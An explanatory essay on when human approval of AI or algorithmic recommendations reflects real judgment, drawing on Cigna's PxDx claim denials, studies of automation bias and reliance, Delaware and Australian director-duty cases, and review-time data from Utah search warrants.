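# What makes human sign-off on AI recommendations informed

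## Approval, agreement and independent judgment

A growing number of decisions start as a computer system's output and take effect once a person approves them, which most people take as a sign that somebody judged the case. Early in 2022 a medical director at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, signed a letter refusing to pay for a patient's $350 vitamin D test because it was not "medically necessary". The refusal came from a system called PxDx, which compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepts for it and flags mismatches. Internal records reviewed by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that the same director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Someone working eight-hour days and doing nothing else would have roughly ten seconds for each claim. Cigna's doctors as a group averaged 1.2 seconds per claim over more than 300,000 denials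 in two months. An outside doctor later read the vitamin D patient's file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the purpose of PxDx was to pay routine claims faster. In its answer to a lawsuit over the system, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". As former executives describe it, PxDx is closer to a lookup table than to what most people now call AI. But when a language model drafts the recommendation, a person is still signing off on a system's output, so the same questions about the signature arise.

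A *sign-off* is a person's formal approval of a recommendation, after which the recommendation takes effect. *Rubber-stamping* is giving an approval that the person would also have given if the recommendation had been wrong. This definition is awkward to apply because it depends on what the person would have done in a case that did not occur. When a recommendation is correct, careful and thoughtless approvals produce the same signature. Applying the definition also requires specifying how the recommendation could have been wrong. A doctor who would notice a pregnancy scan billed for a male patient might still approve a denial based on an outdated coverage policy. That doctor is reviewing for billing errors but rubber-stamping with respect to policy errors.

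*Independent judgment* is an assessment of the merits that can lead the approver to reject a wrong recommendation. Company lawyers often use "independent" differently, to describe a director with no personal stake in the outcome. Such a director can still approve every recommendation without assessing it. Because nobody can observe judgment directly, courts, auditors and managers look for *process markers*, which are observable features of a review that they treat as signs of its quality, such as its length or the documents the reviewer opened.

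The Cigna lawsuit has already produced a ruling on whether signing off on a decision counts as making it. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by releasing the denials. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that reading, finding that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plans' plain language. The judge added that doctors who allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. At this stage, the court must take the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling settles what the plans promised but not what Cigna's doctors actually did. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend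 Deadlines* (2026) lists a trial date of November 30, 2027.

European law contains a similar gap. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which seems to require that a person be involved. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person who merely stamps automated outputs can fill that role without providing meaningful oversight, whereas the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "effectively overseen". On this view, someone outside the routine chain of approvals who can actually monitor the system and step in may oversee it better than someone who has to approve every case.

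### Informed, independent and right

The vitamin D patient appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. The reason given in the letter was that the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though the patient wondered how he could have documented one without a test. This doctor had at least one relevant fact from the file and used it in the stated reason, but still got the answer wrong, according to the outside reviewer. An informed decision can therefore be wrong. A person can also be right without knowing anything about the case, since anyone who signs everything from a system that is correct 95% of the time will be correct 95% of the time.

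Being informed is also different from judging independently, though the difference is less obvious. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians' accuracy on medical questions rose from 70.8% on their own to 82.6% when they could see a language model's answer. The physicians also rated whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. When the model was right and the physician was initially wrong, the physician switched to the right answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the model was wrong and the physician was initially right, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation and only 35% with one.

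With a supporting citation, the share of physicians who gave in to a wrong answer rose from 8% to 65%, and the gap between how often they accepted good and bad advice shrank from 26 points to 12. These physicians had more information and had assessed it, yet they were worse at telling the model's good answers from its bad ones. The comparison is between different answers, so the wrong answers with supporting citations may have been more convincing in themselves. Even so, a log recording that the physician checked the source would have looked reassuring in exactly the cases where physicians were most likely to give in to a wrong answer.

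Independent judgment also needs some power to act. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat intervention as depending on both understanding when action is needed and having enough control to take it. Even an informed reviewer who sees an error cannot stop the wrong decision without the power to reject the recommendation.

### The four outcomes of a review

*Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong recommendation, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a right one. *Discrimination* is how much more often a reviewer accepts right recommendations than wrong ones, so a reviewer who accepts both at the same rate has none. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance based on the same idea, that people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

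An experiment with used cars supplies numbers for all four outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices in 16 car listings were reasonable or too high. Each person saw an AI's verdict alongside the listing. The researchers picked the listings so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time, and varied how much of its reasoning people saw. Averaged over the four versions of the display, the 3,840 decisions came out like this:

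| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (75% of decisions) | 54.2% | 20.8% (under-reliance) |
| AI is wrong (25% of decisions) | 15.3% (over-reliance) | 9.7% |

Participants accepted about 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice, a difference of 11 points. They rejected about 30% of the advice overall, a rate that would not by itself suggest rubber-stamping, but more than two thirds of those rejections were mistakes. Participants were correct 64% of the time, whereas accepting all the advice unread would have made them correct 75% of the time.

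Accuracy can also improve when people get barely any better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Participants were correct 61.8% of the time with the plainest display and 66.9% with the fullest. Their acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but their acceptance of incorrect advice also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%. Accuracy improved mostly because participants agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right.

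Agreement also makes reliance hard to measure, because a person who approves a recommendation may have deferred to it or may have reached the same answer alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) deals with this by defining reliance only for cases where the AI's recommendation, *y*ᴬᴵ, differs from the human's own, *y*ᴴ. If *a* is the action the person finally takes, the level of reliance is Pr[*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ], the probability of following the AI given a disagreement.

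To use a definition like that, researchers have to record what people think before they see the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The "switch fraction" is how often people change their first answer to the AI's, and the "weight of advice" is how far they move towards it on a numerical scale. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also compares first and final answers, and reserves "over-reliance" for people who had the right answer and dropped it for the AI's wrong one. Counting everyone who accepted a wrong recommendation is broader, because it includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. An ordinary sign-off records no first answer, so an auditor usually has to use the broader count.

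The measured rate of automation bias also depends on which assessments are counted. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Twenty-nine of the switches corrected an error and 38 introduced one. The paper reports automation bias at about 7%, which is 38 divided by 560. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the figure understates how often wrong advice misled pathologists.

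Under-reliance on AI can be a bigger problem than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Over-reliance rose above 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The concept predates current AI and comes from research on people who supervised machines in cockpits and control rooms. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this idea to present-day AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. *Trusting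 the Tool* (2026) summarises research after Bainbridge that separated errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omissions are easy to overlook when discussing sign-off, because the recommendation may be sound in what it does cover. An influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, described in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), covered aviation, medicine and the military and explained the bias by how people divide limited attention. This makes the bias less foolish than it sounds, since someone with ten things to watch will look least at the one that hardly ever fails.

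People show the same bias with AI, though its size varies with the task and the interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. The EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and they warn that measures against it could make overseers discount good outputs, as the car buyers above did to their detriment.

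### Three reviewers

An invented example makes the measures easier to compare. An AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right and 5 wrong. Reviewer A approves all 100. Reviewer B rejects 4 of the 5 wrong ones and, by mistake, 2 of the right ones. Reviewer C rejects 6 at random, perhaps because a manager has complained that reviewers never reject anything. C's figures are averages over many random draws.

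| | Approvals | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 95 |
| B | 94 | 98% | 20% | 78 points | 97 |
| C | 94 | 94% | 94% | 0 points | about 90 |

B and C have the same approval rate, so a manager looking at a dashboard that counts approvals could not tell B, who catches most errors, from C, whose decisions are no better than chance. Counting correct decisions is only slightly more informative. B makes just 2 more correct decisions than A per 100 cases, although B catches four out of five errors and A catches none.

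If the AI is right with probability *q*, the reviewer's accuracy is *q* times the share of right advice accepted, plus (1 − *q*) times the share of wrong advice rejected. When *q* is 0.95, the reviewer's handling of wrong advice can change accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. A reviewer who rejects more than 1 in 19 of the right recommendations will therefore decide fewer cases correctly than one who approves everything, even if they catch every AI error. Whether that makes them a worse reviewer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital might accept several needless second looks to stop one wrong operation.

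Having few errors to count also makes reviewers harder to judge. C has about a 27% chance of rejecting at least one of the five wrong recommendations by luck, so one catch, however impressive, is weak evidence of independent judgment. Catching four would be much stronger evidence, since random rejection would do that only about once in 50,000 tries. Even B's record is imprecise, because four catches out of five are consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99% (95% confidence interval). A better AI makes fewer natural errors to learn from, so some organisations use planted errors, which are wrong recommendations inserted on purpose to see whether the reviewer catches them.

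### When a marker predicts judgment

An outsider can often see only the process markers. A marker is evidence of judgment if it appears more often in real reviews than in rubber stamps, and the larger the ratio between the two rates, the stronger the evidence.

Suppose a marker, such as the reviewer having opened the underlying file, appears in 80% of real reviews and 40% of rubber stamps, and an auditor initially thinks an approval is equally likely to be either. Out of 200 approvals, the auditor would then expect 100 real reviews, 80 of them with the marker, and 100 rubber stamps, 40 of them with the marker. Of the 120 approvals with the marker, 80 (67%) are real reviews. Of the 80 without it, 20 (25%) are. The marker therefore gives the auditor some reassurance, but one in three approvals that have it is still a rubber stamp.

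The auditor's starting estimate matters just as much. In a department where only one approval in ten is a real review, the same marker raises the chance that an approval was a real review from 10% to 18%. For an auditor who started at even odds, a second marker of the same strength would raise the chance from 67% to 80%, provided the two markers are independent within each kind of review. Often they won't be, because someone who opens the file will usually also spend longer on the case. Counting both facts at full strength then counts much of the same evidence twice.

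Some markers are much stronger evidence in one direction than in the other. If a review took 1.2 seconds, the reviewer almost certainly didn't read the patient's file, but a ten-minute review is only weak evidence that they did. The same is true of any marker that is almost always present in a real review but can easily accompany a rubber stamp.

The discussion so far treats approvals as interchangeable, but they differ both between reviewers and between one reviewer's reviews. Suppose careful reviewers take longer than careless ones, and every reviewer takes longer over hard cases. An auditor who compares reviewers will find that the slow ones do better. A *within-person comparison*, which compares the same reviewer's good and bad reviews, may find more mistakes in the slow reviews, because those were the hard cases. A manager choosing reviewers needs the comparison between people, while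 an auditor deciding which of a reviewer's approvals to reopen needs the within-person comparison.

The used-car experiment shows why it isn't enough to look only at who reviewed a recommendation. Once Mishra and colleagues had allowed for the differences between listings, they found practically no variation between participants in how likely they were to decide correctly, and a great deal of variation between listings. Participants' individual scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, but for 16 decisions at 64% accuracy, luck alone would produce about 12. On that task, an observer would have learned almost nothing from knowing who had reviewed a listing. Professionals with unequal training probably differ more than these amateurs did. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, for instance, some strong teams under-relied on the AI and some weak ones over-relied on it. A single reviewer can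 also change over a day or a month, which an observer can't tell from the reviewer's reputation. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one approval prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Making a marker compulsory may not improve judgment, because a marker can predict good judgment without causing it. If careful people open the file, ordering everyone to open it may not make the others more careful. The marker also loses its value as evidence once rubber-stampers comply. It might then appear in 80% of real reviews and 75% of rubber stamps, in which case finding it would raise the probability that a review was real from 50% to only 52%. Some steps do improve judgment when an organisation imposes them. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance.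 A step like that can be worth requiring even if it ends up in every record and so can't help distinguish real reviews from rubber stamps.

To show that a required step works, an experiment must compare people who had to take it with people who did not. Mishra and colleagues made every participant look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether the wait helped. Participants still accepted 61% of the bad advice, even though they spent well over ten times the Cigna average on each listing.

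## What corporate law asks of an informed decision

Company directors spend much of their time approving recommendations that others have prepared. Managers propose a merger or a pay deal, and the board votes on it. If the deal goes badly and shareholders sue, a judge may have to work out, years later, whether the directors made a decision or only signed the proposal. The best-known answers to that question come from Delaware, whose courts have led American company law since the 1980s.

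### The duty of care and the business judgment rule

A director's *duty of care* is the legal duty to act with due attention, which includes becoming informed before deciding. The separate duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests ahead of the company's.

Under the *business judgment rule*, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, without a conflict of interest and on an informed basis. Delaware judges presume that the directors met these conditions, and shareholders who sue have to prove otherwise. If the shareholders succeed, the directors must then show that the deal was entirely fair, as the Delaware Supreme Court explained in 2006. Otherwise, the judge will hardly ever consider whether the deal was a good one.

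The Delaware Supreme Court's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) gives the standard account of what "informed" means. Directors must inform themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them" before deciding. To show that they failed to do so, shareholders must prove *gross negligence*, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse. The term has no sharp boundary. In 1933 a Delaware judge asked whether directors had so little information that they passed "an unintelligent and unadvised judgment". The standard protects directors whose reviews fall anywhere in the wide range between careful and grossly negligent.

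Judges look at how directors decided because looking at results would punish risk-taking. William Chandler, who decided *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2005) in the Delaware Court of Chancery, argued that directors liable for bad outcomes would minimise risk when they should maximise value. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of earning $100 million and a 60% chance of losing $20 million. Shareholders should want it because it earns $28 million on average, even though it will probably lose money. Directors who had to cover losses themselves would turn it down. Chandler also worried that hindsight makes any failed decision easy to fault. He thought markets should deal with poor judgment, and courts should step in only when directors were disloyal or uninformed.

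Delaware judges did not always put method first. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule*, a case note in the Washington University Law Quarterly, contrasts *Van Gorkom* with a 1974 ruling on a hurried sale of oil and gas assets, in which the judge thought the ultimate question was "not one of method, but of value".

### Smith v. Van Gorkom

Trans Union leased railway cars and had more tax credits than its profits allowed it to use. In 1980 its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, who was nearing compulsory retirement, began to think about selling the company. His finance chief, Donald Romans, had done rough sums on a leveraged buy-out, in which a buyer borrows most of the price and repays the loans out of the company's own cash. The repayments looked very easy at $50 a share and very difficult at $60. Van Gorkom settled on $55 and took that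 figure to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. The price therefore reflected what a buyer could afford to repay, and nobody had worked out what Trans Union was worth.

Pritzker agreed to $55 and wanted an answer by the evening of Sunday, September 21. That Friday, Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the next day without telling most of the directors what it was about. An hour before the meeting, he told his senior managers about the sale, and nearly all of them opposed it. Romans thought the price was too low.

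Nine of the ten directors attended. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes and did not mention that he had proposed the price himself. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study them. Romans told the board that $55 was within the range of a fair price, but "at the beginning of the range". After about two hours the directors approved the sale. Neither Van Gorkom nor any other director had read the agreement when he signed it that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

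The shareholders sued and lost at trial. The trial judge found it sufficient that the directors had considered the offer on three occasions over four months. In January 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two. The majority looked at what the directors knew on the Saturday they voted, and held that the two later meetings had not remedied the defects in that vote. At the first of these, in October, the board approved amendments that nobody had yet written down, and the written version made it harder to accept a rival bid. By the second, in January, when the directors went through the whole history, a contract bound the company and they could no longer simply reject the offer.

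The majority found that on that Saturday the directors did not know the company's value or Van Gorkom's part in setting the price. They had approved the sale in two hours, without prior notice or an emergency that justified the hurry. The directors pointed out that $55 was 48% above the last closing share price. The majority thought this proved little, because the directors themselves believed that the market undervalued Trans Union.

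The majority required "credible contemporary evidence" that directors knew what they were doing, but it did not require any particular procedure. Directors need not hire an outside valuer or read every word of a contract.

The most useful part of the opinion covers the questions the directors didn't ask. None of them asked Romans why he had put $55 at the bottom of his range, whether they could see his study, or whether his staff could value the company in the 36 hours that remained. A single obvious question would have exposed the weakness in the recommendation. The judges knew from Romans's testimony broadly how he would have answered. His calculations were rough and concerned borrowing, not value, and he thought the offer was inadequate.

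The court never found that $55 a share was too low. It sent the case back for a hearing on what Trans Union's shares had been worth, with damages due only if the value was more than $55. The directors had therefore breached their duty whether or not they had made a bad deal.

Whether the directors were rubber-stamping depends on the kind of error. They knew the shares traded at about $38, so they would presumably have refused an offer of $35. But if the company was worth $65 a share, nothing in front of them would have shown it. They could judge the offer against the market price, but they were rubber-stamping on the company's underlying value, which was what they had to decide.

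### The dissenters' case

Justice John McNeilly, one of the two dissenters, wrote that the majority opinion read like "an advocate's closing address to a hostile jury". He thought his colleagues had ignored how experienced the directors were and how well they knew the company. The five who worked for Trans Union had been there for a combined 116 years. Four of the five outsiders were chief executives of large companies, and one of those had been involved in more than 30 takeovers. The board had gone through a new five-year forecast in July and heard the results of an 18-month consultants' study in August. McNeilly thought the directors "knew Trans Union like the back of their hands" and could make an informed decision on the spot.

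He also relied on the search that followed, in which an investment bank approached about 150 companies for a better offer and did not get a firm one. The majority answered that the search was never a fair test. One interested company, a subsidiary of General Electric, was prepared to offer $2 to $5 a share more but needed another 60 to 90 days, which Pritzker refused to allow. Another bidder offered $60 and withdrew within hours.

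McNeilly had a point that people who have studied a company for years may give a decision more thought in two hours than strangers would in two days, so any test based on time spent has to allow for experience. His argument is weaker for the decision this board faced. The directors knew how Trans Union ran, but they had never discussed selling it. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the forecast or the consultants' study, and neither document contained a valuation of the company. The directors could not have learned where the $55 price came from through long experience of leasing railcars, just as a doctor cannot learn from experience what an AI's recommendation was based on.

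### Waivers, fairness opinions and better decisions

The ruling alarmed company boards. *The Ascendance of the Delaware Supreme Court in American Corporate Law* (Thompson, 2025) reports that the outcry over liability, insurance premiums and people's willingness to serve as directors was so great that Delaware's legislature acted the following year. It let companies adopt a clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, though not of the duty of loyalty. By January 1999, 43 states had similar statutes, and most listed companies used them. A careless director of a large American company can therefore still breach the duty of care, but will usually pay no damages.

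Even so, Thompson writes that the opinion changed how directors behave, because law firms built it into their advice to boards. The case note had predicted more formal decision-making, with proper notice and supporting documents, and that boards would hire investment bankers at considerable cost. Fairness opinions, letters from a bank stating that a price is fair in financial terms, did become a routine part of large American mergers, although the court had said the law did not require them. Because careful and careless boards now both obtain these letters, having one is little evidence that a board was careful.

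It is much harder to establish whether boards also became better at turning down bad deals. A thicker file is evidence only that their procedure changed. To show that decisions improved, a researcher would have to compare the deals boards approved and rejected before and after 1985, but much else changed at about the same time. The waivers removed most of the financial threat to directors a year later, and between 1983 and 1986 the same court also rewrote the rules on hostile takeovers and on deals with controlling shareholders. An improvement in mergers after 1985 could have come from any of these changes, or from none. Comparing companies that adopted a waiver with companies that did not would help, but companies choose whether to adopt one, and those that do may differ in other ways.

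### Michael Ovitz's pay

Twenty years after *Van Gorkom*, the Walt Disney Company's directors faced a 37-day trial over an executive's pay deal. Disney had hired Michael Ovitz, a co-founder of Hollywood's leading talent agency, as its president in 1995 and dismissed him fourteen months later. His contract entitled him to a severance payment of about $130 million, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *In re the Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006).

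The shareholders' complaint about the process looked a lot like the one against Trans Union's board. A four-member compensation committee had approved the terms of Ovitz's contract in a meeting of about an hour that also covered other business. Two of the four, the actor Sidney Poitier and the newspaper publisher Ignacio Lozano, had done little beforehand except take phone calls from their colleagues. The committee saw a summary of the main terms but not the draft contract. Chandler nevertheless ruled for the directors, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision. He compared the two cases point by point:

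| | Trans Union's board, 1980 | Disney's compensation committee, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Sale of the whole company for about $734 million | One executive's pay, at a company with almost $19 billion in annual revenue |
| Notice | Less than a day, with no stated purpose | More than a month, after a press release |
| Discussion | About two hours, the first ever on a sale | About 25 to 30 minutes, after earlier conversations |
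| Documents | None | A summary of the main terms |
| Advice | A rough study of borrowing, described aloud | A pay consultant's analysis, passed on by two members |
| Senior managers | Opposed | Generally in favour |
| Ruling | Grossly negligent | No breach |

Disney's committee won, though it spent a quarter of the time that the board selling its company had spent. Chandler said the difference in length did not help to show whether the committee had discussed the contract adequately, because its members already knew what they were meeting about. He also gave weight to the stakes, since selling a company calls for more care than approving a contract whose cost was small next to Disney's income, however large it looks to an outsider.

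Chandler wrote that the directors' conduct "fell significantly short of the best practices of ideal corporate governance". The committee's chairman, Irwin Russell, had accepted Ovitz's claim to earn $20 million to $25 million a year without checking it. Russell was also the personal lawyer of Disney's chief executive, who was an old friend of Ovitz, so someone else should have negotiated. But Chandler found that none of this amounted to gross negligence. He compared directors with doctors, whom courts require to provide competent treatment, not ideal treatment.

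The payment that caused the lawsuit is the clearest example of the gap between the two standards. The pay consultant, Graef Crystal, had not calculated in advance what it would cost to dismiss Ovitz early without fault. Chandler blamed Crystal for that omission and held that the committee had relied on him in good faith. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Business Judgment Safe Harbour*, the appeal judges said that a model committee would have received a spreadsheet before its first meeting, prepared with an expert's help and showing what Ovitz could receive in each circumstance. The directors could escape liability without that spreadsheet, even though whether a committee had one would be among the first things to check when predicting if it would notice an overgenerous severance clause.

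The case also shows how unreliable a record of a review can be. The complaint in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2003) relied on the minutes, which suggested that the committee had spent longer on a $250,000 fee for Russell than on Ovitz's whole contract. At that earlier stage, Chandler had to take the shareholders' allegations as true. At trial, Lozano recalled spending perhaps four times as long on Ovitz as on the fee, and Russell put the Ovitz discussion at 25 to 30 minutes. Chandler believed them but remarked that fuller minutes would have been extremely helpful. Both kinds of evidence have faults, since minutes leave things out and the witnesses were defendants recalling a meeting from nine years earlier.

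*Van Gorkom* remains unusual. According to Open Casebook's *In re Walt Disney Co. Derivative Litigation*, *Disney* is the closest Delaware courts have come since then, after a full trial, to making directors with no personal stake pay damages. Disney had adopted a liability waiver of its own, but the judges took the extra step of finding that the directors had met the ordinary standard of care.

### Australia's rational belief

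Australia's business judgment rule is in section 180(2) of its Corporations Act. To use it as a defence, a director must have made the judgment in good faith for a proper purpose and had no material personal interest in it. The director must also have informed themselves "to the extent they reasonably believe to be appropriate", and must rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. That belief counts as rational unless no reasonable person in the director's position would hold it.

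The Australian rule differs from Delaware's in two ways that matter for sign-off. Delaware judges ask what material information was reasonably available, whereas Australian judges start from how much information the director thought was enough and then ask whether that belief was reasonable. Also, on the current authorities, Australian directors have to prove that they met the conditions, while in Delaware the shareholders have to prove that the directors did not.

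In a May 2026 lecture, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the Chief Justice of New South Wales discussed the meaning of "rational" (Bell, 2026). He explained that one Australian judge has held that a belief is rational if the director reasoned towards it, even unconvincingly, but is not rational if no arguable reasoning supports it. Another judge, in *ASIC v Rich* (2009), held that the defence covers only decisions that directors consciously make, so it does not protect directors on questions they never considered.

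Bell thought it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could use the defence, because the belief has to be the director's own and the AI's reasoning may be impossible to inspect. Bell is a judge, but he gave this opinion in a lecture, so it is not binding. He also cited scholars who think that if boards can use AI tools to learn things they could not otherwise find out, a board that ignores those tools may one day struggle to show that it was informed.

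Requiring a rational belief comes closer to requiring independent judgment than a list of documents and meeting times does, because it concerns the director's own reasoning. But the requirement is easy to meet. The Cigna doctor who turned down the vitamin D patient's appeal had an arguable reason, so that mistaken decision would probably have passed a similar test.

### Deciding and overseeing

These rules apply to decisions. Directors must also oversee the company in general, and courts treat failures of oversight differently. In a 1971 Delaware ruling that the *Van Gorkom* majority quoted, general awareness of a matter did not count as a decision about it. Directors and committees had mentioned certain transactions here and there, but nothing showed that "director judgment was brought to bear with specificity" on them.

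Ovitz's dismissal from Disney is the opposite case. The board never voted on it. Chandler found that the chief executive had the power to dismiss Ovitz without the board and that the board had no duty to act, so the directors were not required to inform themselves about the decision.

Shareholders make an oversight claim when they complain that directors failed to notice wrongdoing. In a 1963 case over price-fixing by employees, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors could trust their staff until they had reason to suspect wrongdoing. Since 1996, Delaware judges have tied oversight claims to bad faith, which makes them hard to win, though Thompson notes more recent cases over listeria outbreaks and plane crashes.

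The same distinction applies to AI systems that need human approval. A Cigna doctor who releases a denial is deciding one patient's claim, while the executives who chose PxDx, set its rules and watch its error rate are overseeing a system. A company can do one job well and the other badly. Regular audits of the system do not show that anyone judged a particular patient's case, and a careful doctor may be unable to tell that the system's list of accepted diagnoses is out of date.

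### Time, materials and reliance

Three tests for an individual approval come out of these cases, and none of them is as simple as its name.

In judging whether the directors had taken enough time, the *Van Gorkom* majority considered the length of the meeting, whether the directors had notice of its subject, whether they had considered that subject before and whether an emergency justified the rush. Pritzker, the buyer, had demanded the deadline, and nobody on the board asked him to extend it. Disney's committee could decide quickly because its members arrived prepared.

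The test of materials is whether the reviewer had information that could have shown the recommendation to be wrong. Trans Union's directors had the share price history, but they could not tell from it whether the market had undervalued the company, and more documents of the same kind would not have helped. Judges do not expect directors to read everything, and Australian courts have since considered in *Healey* and *Bekier* how much of a long board pack directors must master.

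Reliance is the hardest of the three to judge from outside, because nearly every director has to trust somebody. Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts, but the *Van Gorkom* majority refused to count what Trans Union's board had heard as such reports. Van Gorkom was describing an agreement he had not read, and Romans's study addressed a different question from the one before the board. The majority wanted "good faith, not blind, reliance", which in practice meant asking how the adviser had reached the figure. Disney's committee, by contrast, relied on Crystal without following all of his recommendations. Chandler saw nothing wrong with that, since an expert is supposed to help the board decide rather than decide for it.

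### A liability standard and a predictor

Judges built these tests to decide who is liable, so the tests may not predict whether a person approving AI outputs would have caught a wrong recommendation. The judges in *Van Gorkom* and *Disney* saw one disputed deal at a time and did not derive their tests by comparing boards that caught bad deals with boards that missed them. Shareholders also rarely sue over a hasty approval that makes them money, so the cases that reach court cannot show how often hasty boards go wrong.

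The law also sets a lenient standard on purpose, so that directors will take risks. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of real reviews and 80% of rubber stamps would pass a test for gross negligence. An auditor who starts at even odds and learns that an approval passed should raise the probability of a real review only from 50% to 55%. If the approval failed, the probability should fall to about 5%. Such a test can therefore identify very poor reviews, but it is nearly useless for certifying sound ones.

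The law also expects less care when less is at stake, so a review can meet the legal standard and still miss an important error. Chandler reasonably expected less care over one executive's contract than over the sale of a company. But a reviewer who has not seen the severance figures is unlikely to notice an error in them, however small the sum is next to the company's revenue.

Part of the courts' reasoning still holds despite the objection, because it does not depend on statistics. A reviewer who has no information that could reveal an error can catch it only by luck. This applies to a doctor reviewing an AI's denial as much as it did to Trans Union's board reviewing a price. The majority's treatment of Romans can also be adapted to check any approval, by identifying the question that would have exposed the flaw and seeing whether the reviewer asked it or already knew the answer.

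Only measurement can show whether people catch more errors when reviews are longer, files are fuller or advisers are better questioned. This is hard to measure in boards, because a board sells its company once and nobody learns for certain what the right price was. It is much easier to measure in approvals of AI outputs, because an organisation that makes thousands of them can plant errors and see which reviewers and which reviews catch them.

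## Time spent on the review

Time is the easiest process marker to collect, because most software already logs when a reviewer opened a case and when they decided it. The marker is the number of minutes spent on a decision relative to the amount of reading it required. Two minutes is enough time to review a one-paragraph expense claim, but far too little for a merger agreement.

### The reading-time floor

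An ordinary reader reads about 240 words a minute. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses a figure of 238, from a meta-analysis of adults silently reading non-fiction. At 240 words a minute, a 6,000-word file takes 25 minutes to read. Someone who approves it after two minutes has had time to read 480 words, or 8% of the file, and would have needed to read 3,000 words a minute to finish it.

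The calculation can rule out a full reading but can't confirm one, since a reviewer may spend the 25 minutes on something else. Trans Union's directors, for example, met for two hours without learning how the sale price had been set.

An auditor should assume a fast reading speed before accusing a reviewer of approving a file too quickly. The fastest speed de Figueiredo and colleagues consider is 650 words a minute, which is closer to skimming. At that speed the 6,000-word file takes just over nine minutes, so a two-minute approval is still too short. A twelve-minute approval is too short at 240 words a minute but long enough at 650, so it would be unfair to hold it against the reviewer.

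The auditor also has to decide how much of the file the reviewer needed to read. Some of it may be standard wording, or an earlier version the reviewer already knows. A review time below the floor shows only that the reviewer skipped part of the file. They may still have caught an error on the first page, but not one that only the unread pages could have revealed.

### Search warrants in Utah

Judges who approve search warrants do a job much like sign-off. A police officer makes the case for a search in a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it justifies the search. Utah handles these requests electronically, and the system records when the judge opens the document and when they decide. de Figueiredo and colleagues obtained the times for 33,465 reviews between March 2017 and January 2020.

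The median review of a warrant application took 3 minutes 3 seconds. The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds, and a tenth of approvals took 57 seconds or less. Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. A 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds, so electronic systems don't fully explain the speed.

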